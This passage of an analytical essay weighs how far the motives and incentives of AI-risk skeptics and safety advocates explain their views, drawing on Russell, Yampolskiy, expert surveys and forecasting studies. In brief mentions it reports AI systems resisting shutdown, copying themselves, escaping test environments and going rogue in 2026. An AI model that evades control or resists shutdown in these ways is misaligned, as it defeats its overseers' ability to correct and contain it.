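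He then suspected two motives. One was a wish to be rid of the gorilla problem, his name for the question of whether people could stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He called this "a very uncomfortable prospect for the AI researcher", and the problem disappears if such machines are impossible. The other was tribalism, "the instinct to circle the wagons" against supposed attacks on AI. In the magazine article, he mentioned only tribalism and called it the main reason.

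The panel's sentence appears in the first paragraph of an overview, where the panel contrasts the AI of films and novels with software that makes driving safer and helps children learn. Its task was to describe AI's likely effects on a typical North American city by 2030. In its summary, the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", a claim about the near future.

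Russell's paraphrase is stronger than the original. The panel wrote "probably", and they were writing about a race of robots like those in films, not about human-level AI. Russell was still right to object, because even "probably" impossible is a claim about the whole future, and the panel gave no reason for it in a report about the next 15 years. The claim also looks much less plausible now that AI has outdone generations of mathematicians.

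His guess about motives has some support in the same report. AI100's panel warned that if society approached AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", the resulting mistakes would slow its development or drive it underground, hindering work on making it safe. People who believe this have a reason to play down frightening possibilities.

The panel members may also have believed what they wrote. In Etzioni's anonymous poll the same year, a quarter of the fellows who replied said that superintelligence would never arrive. An anonymous answer does little to defend the tribe, so at least some experts probably held this view sincerely. Russell hedged his guess with "I suspect", but he gave no evidence about what any panel member thought.

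### Did Russell's explanations replace his answers?

The table sets out six arguments from Russell's chapter, with the motive or mistake he saw behind each and the answer he gave.

| Skeptics' argument | Russell's explanation | Russell's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is probably impossible | Discomfort and tribalism | Nothing suggests that the brain is a physical limit, and physicists were wrong to call atomic energy impossible |
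| People who warn about AI are Luddites | Misunderstanding and tribalism | Nuclear engineers who want to control fission are not against technology |
| Nobody can control research | Fear of "a ban on my research" | Biologists have restricted some of their own research |
| Warnings ignore the benefits of AI | A "tribal notion" that mentioning risks means opposing AI | Without benefits nobody would build AI, and without safety there will be no benefits |
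| Talking about the risks does harm | Worry about funding | If nobody knows about the risks, nobody will pay for work on them |
| A culture of safety will prevent disasters | None | Such a culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong |

Russell gave an answer in all six cases. He sometimes began with the skeptics' motive, as with the argument that nobody can control research, but he then discussed the argument at length. He pointed to biology, where researchers in the 1970s paused some experiments that moved genes between organisms, and the pause led to detailed safety rules. More than fifty countries later banned inherited changes to the human genome. But Russell conceded a good part of the skeptics' point. He admitted that the lesson for AI was mixed, because editing embryos requires special equipment and takes place in a branch of medicine that governments already watch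 closely. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet proposed a plausible rule for limiting research on general AI.

Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made the argument about benefits. Zuckerberg said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell set aside the "tribal notion" in half a sentence and turned to nuclear power. After the Chernobyl accident, the world opened new nuclear plants at about a tenth of the previous rate. A single disaster can therefore deprive people of most of a technology's benefits, which gives its supporters a reason to discuss the risks.

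Russell was harsher about Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. He reduced the position of Atkinson and the AI100 panel to "Don't mention the risks; it would be bad for funding." Neither had used those words, but ITIF (2016) did argue that needless panic could slow AI by discouraging public and private investment. Its stated concern was that less investment would mean fewer benefits for everyone, whereas Russell's summary makes this public argument sound like an admission of self-interest.

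Russell's best answer to the appeal to expertise was to check what the experts had said. *Popular Science* had reported that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence. Russell pointed out that the article relied on four researchers, all of whom had said in their interviews that the long-term safety of AI was an important issue.

### "I have yet to see such an objection"

In *Book Review*, his review of the book, Alexander (2020) quoted Russell's remark that reasonable objections might exist but that he had "yet to see such an objection". Alexander thought that Russell had treated the skeptics' arguments "with the contempt they deserve". He considered whether Russell had gone too far and decided that he hadn't, because Russell was defending only the modest claim that if technology keeps advancing, AI will at some point become smarter than people, and maybe we should worry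 about that.

This is a fair defense against someone who says superhuman AI is impossible or the phrase is meaningless. It doesn't justify contempt for critics such as Karnofsky, who accepted the modest claim and disputed a more specific one.

Russell's remark is also narrower than it sounds. He said he had seen no reasonable objection to the view that "poorly designed superintelligent machines" would be a serious risk. Few people would object to that, since a superintelligent machine that wasn't dangerous would hardly count as poorly designed. The remark doesn't address LeCun's argument that competent engineers would not build such a badly designed machine.

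Russell ended the chapter by quoting Alexander's joke that skeptics and believers hold nearly the same position. If that were true, it would be odd to accuse one side of denial. In the magazine article, Russell asked AI researchers to give up "tribal name-calling", although he himself called what some of them were doing "tribalism".

### Yampolskiy's "inconvenient truth"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, made motives a much larger part of his case. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he wrote that a vocal group of skeptics was "unwilling to accept this inconvenient truth". He compared the AI industry to tobacco companies that had called cigarettes safe and oil companies that had dismissed global warming.

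He argued that AI researchers would find it very hard to accept that their work was dangerous, because their funding, reputations and stock options depended on that work. He quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He also had direct evidence, because some senior researchers had contacted him and a co-author after they wrote about how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI. The researchers were worried about the paper's effect on AI research funding.

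Yampolskiy called the conflict of interest "unquestionable", and it is hard to deny that one existed. But he treated it as an explanation of what skeptics believed, when a conflict of interest only gives someone a reason to be biased. He also thought researchers might have a "Terminator-aversion" that made them associate every warning with Hollywood, and that some people might reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatened their self-worth.

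The comparison with climate change has a serious flaw. Climate scientists largely agree that people are warming the planet, so someone who denies it disagrees with the relevant experts. Yampolskiy defined AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", but he was mainly describing a consensus among safety researchers. Elsewhere in the paper, he acknowledged that most mainstream AI researchers were skeptical. He disputed the objection that most AI researchers weren't worried, and added that facts don't depend on a vote. That reply is reasonable, but it applies equally to a consensus of safety researchers.

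His account of who counts as an expert has a similar problem. He wanted readers to discount skeptics outside AI, such as psychologists and web developers, because they lack training, and many skeptics in the field, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. This leaves safety researchers as the only qualified judges, and few people choose that career unless they already think AI is dangerous. At the end of the paper, he proposed juries of scientists from outside the field to judge the evidence impartially. This was a better idea, though it is hard to reconcile with his complaint about outsiders.

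He listed more than 30 objections and replied to nearly all of them, usually in a few sentences. He even replied to objections he had filed under "Biased". To skeptics who said that many safety researchers don't write code, he answered that people can understand the danger of a pandemic without working in a laboratory. He also called skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and acknowledged that he would benefit if his field flourished.

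Yampolskiy returned to the subject two years later in a longer survey with the same main title. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) promised to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". Later in the survey, however, they wrote that they could not "in good faith comment" on whether any skeptic had a hidden agenda, and invited readers to think about motives on both sides. They mostly attributed skepticism to confusion, sorting the skeptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and blaming the lack of urgency about AI on "a lack of education".

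Calling a critic confused can also hide a weak answer. They wrote that Loosemore did not understand that a machine could be perfectly stable while pursuing a wrong goal. This answers his claim that such a machine would be too unstable to become dangerous, but like Bensinger's 2013 essay, it leaves out his suggestion that the machine check its plans with its programmers.

*Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, the campaign group PauseAI's online summary of the survey, lists the skeptics' arguments with an answer to each and concludes that skeptics generally show "flawed reasoning". It does not appeal to skeptics' motives, and its case is no weaker without them.

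### Baum on skepticism as a political tool

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had made the comparison with tobacco more carefully. In 2018 he published two papers, which he introduced in *October Newsletter* as a statement of the problem and a set of solutions. The first, "Superintelligence skepticism as a political tool", distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which aims at a better understanding of a question, from politicized skepticism, which has another aim, such as avoiding regulation or protecting a field's funding.

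Baum saw hints of politicized skepticism among AI academics, company leaders and public intellectuals. But he thought much of the skepticism he had read was honest, and he found nothing on the scale of the tobacco industry's campaigns. He did not take a position on whether the skeptics were right. He thought Pinker's reasoning about superintelligence was poor and might serve a larger story about human progress, but as far as he knew, nobody had documented Pinker's motives.

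He also pointed out that a company could avoid regulation by expressing concern about superintelligence to look responsible. If both doubt and concern can serve a company's financial interests, an observer can't tell from those interests alone which is sincere.

In his second paper, Baum discussed how to prevent and correct "superintelligence misinformation". Calling a statement misinformation presupposes that somebody knows it is false, but Baum had written in the first paper that experts had reached no consensus. Yampolskiy adopted Baum's advice as a way to reduce skepticism among AI researchers, including the suggestion to "create reputation costs" for spreading misinformation. Such penalties might be a good way to deal with a company that lies about its products, but if people used them against honest critics, safety researchers would have more trouble finding out where they were wrong.

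### Safety writers on their own motives

According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, MIRI leaders Yudkowsky and Soares also quote Sinclair's remark about salaries in their 2025 book, to help explain why people keep building AI that could kill everyone. They acknowledged that readers could ask about their incentives too. In an online supplement, *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?*, they wrote that MIRI pays their salaries out of donations from people who think the issue is important, and that the book might bring in more. They added that they had other ways to make money and would love to be wrong.

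Other people in the safety community explained disagreement more generously. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggested that many machine learning researchers distrust abstract arguments with little direct evidence, and are not mainly afraid of making extreme predictions. On this account, a skeptic can understand the argument, have nothing to gain by rejecting it, and still think that arguments of this type often fail. In 2016, Conitzer had similarly attributed his colleagues' wariness to their field's history of broken promises.

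Some safety researchers also objected to contempt on their own side. When LessWrong readers discussed the Facebook debate about the coffee robot, one took comfort that people who argued so badly might be unable to build anything dangerous. Another replied that it is easy to score points against an outside group and much harder to explain a disagreement so the other side can follow it. A later comment pointed out that Russell had made some sharp remarks early in the debate that could have derailed it.

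### Luddites, believers and alpha males

Skeptics explained their opponents' views in the same ways, and often more rudely. In December 2015, ITIF nominated "alarmists" including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking for its annual Luddite Award. Atkinson, ITIF's president, said in ITIF (2015) that the award was meant to show how "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology can stifle progress". The alarmists won with 27 percent of a public vote. According to The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, Atkinson then said that of course neither man was personally a Luddite.

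Etzioni attributed the fear of AI to ignorance. He compared people who worried about killer robots to weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and said that when we don't know what a technology will do to us, "our fearful minds fill in the details". Russell answered that Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky had both raised concerns about intelligent machines, and that neither was ignorant of computers.

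Pinker gave a psychological explanation, writing that people who imagine AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". This doesn't fit Russell's reasoning, since his coffee robot has no wish to dominate anyone.

Yampolskiy collected dozens of names skeptics had used for safety researchers and their ideas, including "crypto-religious", "luddite", "opportunism", "hype" and "AI weenies". Two skeptics he quotes wrote that only someone "unable to understand the nature of human intelligence" could imagine a computer wiser than a person, then said they meant no insult. The name-calling continued after the 2010s, as seen in the 2026 letters between Pinker and Alexander.

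### Criticisms that got a diagnosis and no answer

Safety writers seldom cited a critic's motives to avoid answering a criticism. The clearest exception is one of the shortest entries in Yampolskiy's paper, about companies that might belittle a competitor's safety methods to promote their own. He wrote, "Such motivated skepticism should be dismissed." Such a company could still be right that a rival's method doesn't work, and engineers could test the method to find out. But Yampolskiy was describing a possible criticism, not answering one that somebody had made.

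More often, safety writers declined to answer an argument because they thought it too weak. In his magazine article, Russell listed three remarks by AI researchers that he said hardly deserved refutation. One was that AI must be harmless because calculators never took over the world. He left out the researchers' names and his replies, though he had answered the remarks in the book. Yampolskiy thought even those answers were unnecessary.

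Yampolskiy also wrote that a group of arguments from a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Ceglowski were too weak to be worth describing. He said their names, which included "Emus" and "My Roommate", hinted at their quality, though he referred readers to other people's replies. In "My Roommate", Ceglowski described the most intelligent person he had ever met, who spent his time lying around and playing video games. Ceglowski was joking, but he was also making the serious point that a brilliant mind might have very little ambition. Safety writers had an answer in instrumental convergence, which Yampolskiy could have given in a sentence.

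## Did incentives explain who was skeptical?

Russell and Yampolskiy were right that many skeptics had something to lose if the public came to see AI as dangerous. But an incentive explains a belief only if the person would have believed something else without it. This is hard to establish for any one person but easier for groups, because we can compare people who had the incentive with people who didn't. The available comparisons suggest that incentives affected what some researchers were willing to say, but people with almost no stake in AI were often just as skeptical.

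### How much to discount a biased expert

Suppose an unbiased expert says "no danger" 80 percent of the time when there is none and 20 percent of the time when there is. The expert is then four times as likely to say it when there is no danger. An expert whose income depends on AI might say it 90 percent of the time when there is no danger and 60 percent of the time when there is, which is only 1.5 times as likely. The second expert's reassurance is still slight evidence of safety, but it is weaker than the first's.

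The same incentive need not weaken a warning. The second expert warns of danger 40 percent of the time when it exists and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't, so a warning favors danger by 4 to 1, as much as the unbiased expert's does. If an expert has a reason to sound the alarm, that incentive weakens their warnings but need not weaken their reassurances, as the table shows with the same numbers reversed.

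| Expert | If the expert says "no danger" | If the expert warns of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 4 to 1 for safety | 4 to 1 for danger |
| Has a reason to reassure | 1.5 to 1 for safety | 4 to 1 for danger |
| Has a reason to warn | 4 to 1 for safety | 1.5 to 1 for danger |

Nobody knows the real percentages for any researcher, so we can't use the table to decide how far to discount what LeCun or Yudkowsky said. The table does suggest that statements are most informative when they go against the speaker's interest or when the speaker has little interest either way. More experts with the same incentive add less evidence than they seem to, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

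### What the experts in Field's survey knew

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy had blamed the skeptics' lack of urgency on a lack of education. Severin Field tested a similar claim in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

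Only 21 percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The term "AI alignment problem" was more familiar, but a third knew no more than the name. People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

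Field concluded that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. Only about 25 people knew "scalable oversight" well, and as many as ten of them may have been safety researchers, so the comparison is partly between people who chose safety research as a career and people who didn't. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated with rejecting the view that the risks are overstated. The correlation was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

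Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. The same two explanations could apply to a similar pattern in Grace and colleagues' much larger survey, where researchers who had thought more about AI risk considered extremely bad outcomes more likely. People can also accept an idea from AI safety without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51 percent agreed that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, although most respondents didn't know the term for the argument that predicts this.

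Field's survey included a small experiment that could have separated the two explanations. It randomly assigned each person a short passage, such as an excerpt from Russell on the dangers of AI or, as a control, a magazine article that didn't mention the subject. The passages had little effect on people's opinions. That counts somewhat against the idea that skeptics just haven't heard the arguments, though a reading of under five minutes is very little education, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey.

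### Comparing industry with academia

If commercial interest caused skepticism, people working for companies should be more dismissive than academics. Field's survey allows a rough comparison. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
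| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Industry respondents were slightly more dismissive than academics on the first two statements and slightly less dismissive on the other three. They disagreed more than even the safety researchers with the statement that safety work wastes time. At most 18 respondents came from industry, so chance could easily produce differences of this size. Academics' grants and reputations also depend on AI, so the comparison can't detect the effect of an interest that both groups share.

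The big surveys have enough respondents to compare academia and industry properly. AI Impacts says the paper on its 2023 survey covers whether the two groups differ, but the estimates people usually quote from it combine them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes another promising source, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. It could show whether people's forecasts change when they change employers, which would be much better evidence about incentives than a single survey can provide.

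### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute took the opposite approach to Field's and gave a few people a great deal of time. Its researchers had already run a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, changed neither side's views much. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

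The institute tested that explanation in its next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The other two, and all the worried participants, were experts in the field. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the two groups read, talked online and by video, and looked for events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

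At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median worried participant gave 25 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. The skeptics' arguments had little to do with the worried group's small drop. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after GPT-4 came out.

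Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement very well, because each group could summarize the other's arguments. Both groups saw about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40 percent chance.

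Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the gap to broader differences in how the two groups reasoned. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of mammoths and other large animals after a more intelligent species arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps, while the skeptics wanted to see an AI do something dangerous. One of the most useful questions the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organization would discover, before 2030, an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap between them. The incidents of 2026, in which agents escaped from their test environments, are closer to what the skeptics asked for than anything they had seen in 2023, so it would be worth asking the same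 22 people again.

The study shows that people don't need a salary from AI to doubt that it is dangerous. Nine of its skeptics were superforecasters, whose reputations depend on being right about elections, wars and prices, and hardly at all on whether people think AI is safe. After weeks of working through the arguments, the median skeptic still thought the danger about 170 times less likely than the median worried participant did.

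We can't learn from the study why any particular AI researcher was skeptical in the 2010s, because hardly any of its skeptics were AI researchers. People with no stake in a question can also be wrong about it. The superforecasters in Todd's comparison predicted AI progress less accurately than AI experts did. Those predictions were about what AI would be able to do, not how dangerous it would be, but the skeptics' estimates of danger depended partly on how fast they expected AI to improve.

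### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn publicly that AI could be catastrophic, but LeCun did not. Pride in their invention can't explain the difference, because all three had much the same scientific legacy to protect.

Hinton's case shows why it helps to separate what people believe from what they say. He was working at Google when he became alarmed. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, notes that Hinton resigned so that he would be freer to "talk about the dangers of AI". The job had not stopped him from reaching an unwelcome conclusion, but it had apparently made stating one in public harder. At 75, with a long career behind him, he had less to lose by leaving than most of his colleagues. He has kept up the warnings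 since. In September 2026 he addressed a briefing for US senators, and Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported his view that AI may develop sub-goals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody misuses it.

Bengio has described his own earlier reluctance to look at the risk. This supports Russell's and Yampolskiy's suspicions better than anything they offered themselves, because it is a researcher's account of his own thinking rather than an opponent's guess. But it is one person's recollection, and someone who has changed his mind may judge his former self too harshly. In 2019 Bengio discussed Russell's coffee robot in public and found merit on both sides, which doesn't look much like denial. AI also improved enormously between 2019 and 2023, and that alone could have persuaded an open-minded skeptic.

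LeCun has since left Meta (formerly Facebook) and started AMI Labs. If he had only been defending his employer, he might have softened after leaving, but he told Forlini in October 2026 that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the article's headline referred to that year's incidents with rogue agents, which he considered entirely preventable. However, he now runs an AI company that Alexander describes as worth $3 billion, which gives him a new reason to say the same thing. A sincere skeptic and a self-interested one would both be expected to talk this way, so his move tells us little about his motives, and retirement would have been a better test.

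Some people risked or gave up money to issue a warning. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Jacob Coxon, who probably gave up millions when he quit Anthropic in September 2026. Their warnings went against their financial interest, so that interest is no reason to discount them. They did get attention in return, however, and Coxon's announcement had 173 million views within a few weeks. Such cases are also a selected sample, because an employee who gradually becomes less worried about AI has no reason to resign in protest or tell the newspapers.

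### Incentives on the safety side

Safety writers had incentives too, though money was probably not the main one at first. In 2013 Yudkowsky was still explaining how MIRI might raise enough to pay a few mathematicians, and a job at Google would have been a better way to get rich from AI. The rewards were more often attention and respect within a small community that thought its work might decide the fate of humanity.

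A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that AI safety researchers, if they are right, may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by deciding that a risk is 2 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The reader claimed only that the two sides' biases were unequal, not that the superforecasters had none. This comparison seems right for superforecasters, but it is less clear for AI researchers, who may also want to think of their work as important and good.

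Friends and colleagues matter too. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what would change their minds, and for each group, one of the most informative events was its own peers changing theirs. This could be conformity, but the researchers thought it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign that people they trusted had learned something new. Either way, members of a community aren't judging independently, so their shared opinion carries less weight than their numbers would suggest.

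By the 2020s there was much more money in AI safety, and some of it funded research on who believed what. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that takes AI risk seriously, helped to fund Grace's large survey. It also funded the Forecasting Research Institute's study, and its staff helped to choose the worried participants. A fellowship in AI safety supported Field's survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in it. These ties are a reason to look closely at how the researchers chose people and worded questions. But the institute's result wasn't convenient for Open Philanthropy, since 80 hours of exposure to the arguments barely changed the skeptics' views.

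LeCun pointed out to Forlini that Holden Karnofsky, who sharply criticized MIRI in 2012, later co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Karnofsky was also on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. LeCun said that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has devoted much of its effort to AI. Having such an agenda may only mean acting on one's beliefs, but anyone judging Karnofsky's opinion of AI companies would want to know about his connections to them.

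Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, satirized how the field chooses its experts by imagining a world that ignored aviation engineers and paid young bloggers to study the danger of superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying drones into people. All the bloggers already thought this was likely. The comparison is unfair, since nobody is spending billions of dollars to create such dogs, but the complaint about selection is reasonable. A field that mainly attracts people who are already convinced will seem to have a consensus whether or not its arguments are good. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* answers that the community includes people from many countries and disciplines, with very different financial interests in AI. That makes a purely financial explanation hard to believe, but it doesn't solve the selection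 problem.

The table of experts also suggests that doubts from within the safety community deserve extra attention. Turner's later doubts about his power-seeking theorems and Grace's objections to the case for AI risk should count for more than the same criticisms from someone who stood to gain by making them.

### Did the warnings serve AI companies?

In the 2010s, safety writers suspected skeptics of protecting the AI industry, but in 2026 many people accused the industry of spreading warnings about AI. Coxon's resignation had set off weeks of news coverage, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for ways to slow AI development. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that run most AI, said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. He said the leaders who warned of one "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).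 Nvidia would lose a great deal of business in a slowdown, so by his own standard Huang's reassurance should be trusted less too.

Ball made a more thoughtful version of the accusation. He thought AI companies had set the terms of the debate by encouraging a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. This may explain why journalists defer to people like Coxon, but it doesn't show that the industry invented the fear of extinction. Ball himself traces the warnings to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

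Alexander answered the charge in October. He distinguished three alleged plots, all of which he called "clearly false": to make the product sound impressive, to distract people from present harms, and to get regulations that would shut out smaller rivals. He first pointed to surveys in which most AI researchers, who are largely academics, see a substantial chance of disaster. The surveys show that people outside the companies are worried, but they don't quite support his stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as people inside, because he gave no matching figure for company employees.

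His evidence about Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is better. Amodei debated Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In the 2017 podcast about OpenAI's safety team, he also worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money. Amodei is unlikely to have invented a fear for marketing years before he had anything to sell.

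Alexander also argued that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb. LeCun, an unlikely ally, told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was bad for the industry and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He thought Amodei was deluded rather than cynical. LeCun and Huang can't both be right about Amodei's motives, because Huang's account implies that Amodei doesn't believe his own warnings.

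Even so, "clearly false" is too strong a judgment of the suspicion about regulation. Amodei can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that his company could afford to follow and a smaller one couldn't. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued that fear of superintelligence is making AI less open and concentrating it in fewer hands. That could be true even if everyone involved is sincere, and the way to find out is to look at the rules they propose.

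Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, turned the accusation on the critics. He collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts with the help of AI tools and found that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had produced or amplified much of the attack on safety advocates. He searched for accounts pushing these attacks, so his study can't show how common such ties are among skeptics in general. He also found active critics with no known connection to the industry, and he accepted that well-funded safety groups deserve suspicion too.

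Gary Marcus, who retold the dopamine drip story in 2012, fits neither side's account of its opponents. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected Coxon's prediction that humanity might be gone within five years. But he also defended Coxon against false stories about his career and argued that AI was already doing harm and carried many real risks, which a critic protecting the industry would be unlikely to write.

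The most searching criticism of Alexander came from an admirer, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In November, Buterin replied to a post in which Alexander had argued against telling worried employees to quit AI companies and alert the public. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he described Alexander as wanting to keep open another plan, in which the more responsible companies would build dangerous AI before anyone else and then use their lead to make it safer. Buterin thought this was much the same as the openly nationalist plan of beating everyone else to powerful AI, because in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and should therefore go faster.

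Alexander's evidence about 2013 doesn't answer this objection. It shows that Amodei thought AI was dangerous before he could profit from it. But he now has an enormous financial interest in a separate belief, that a careful company should therefore build AI first.
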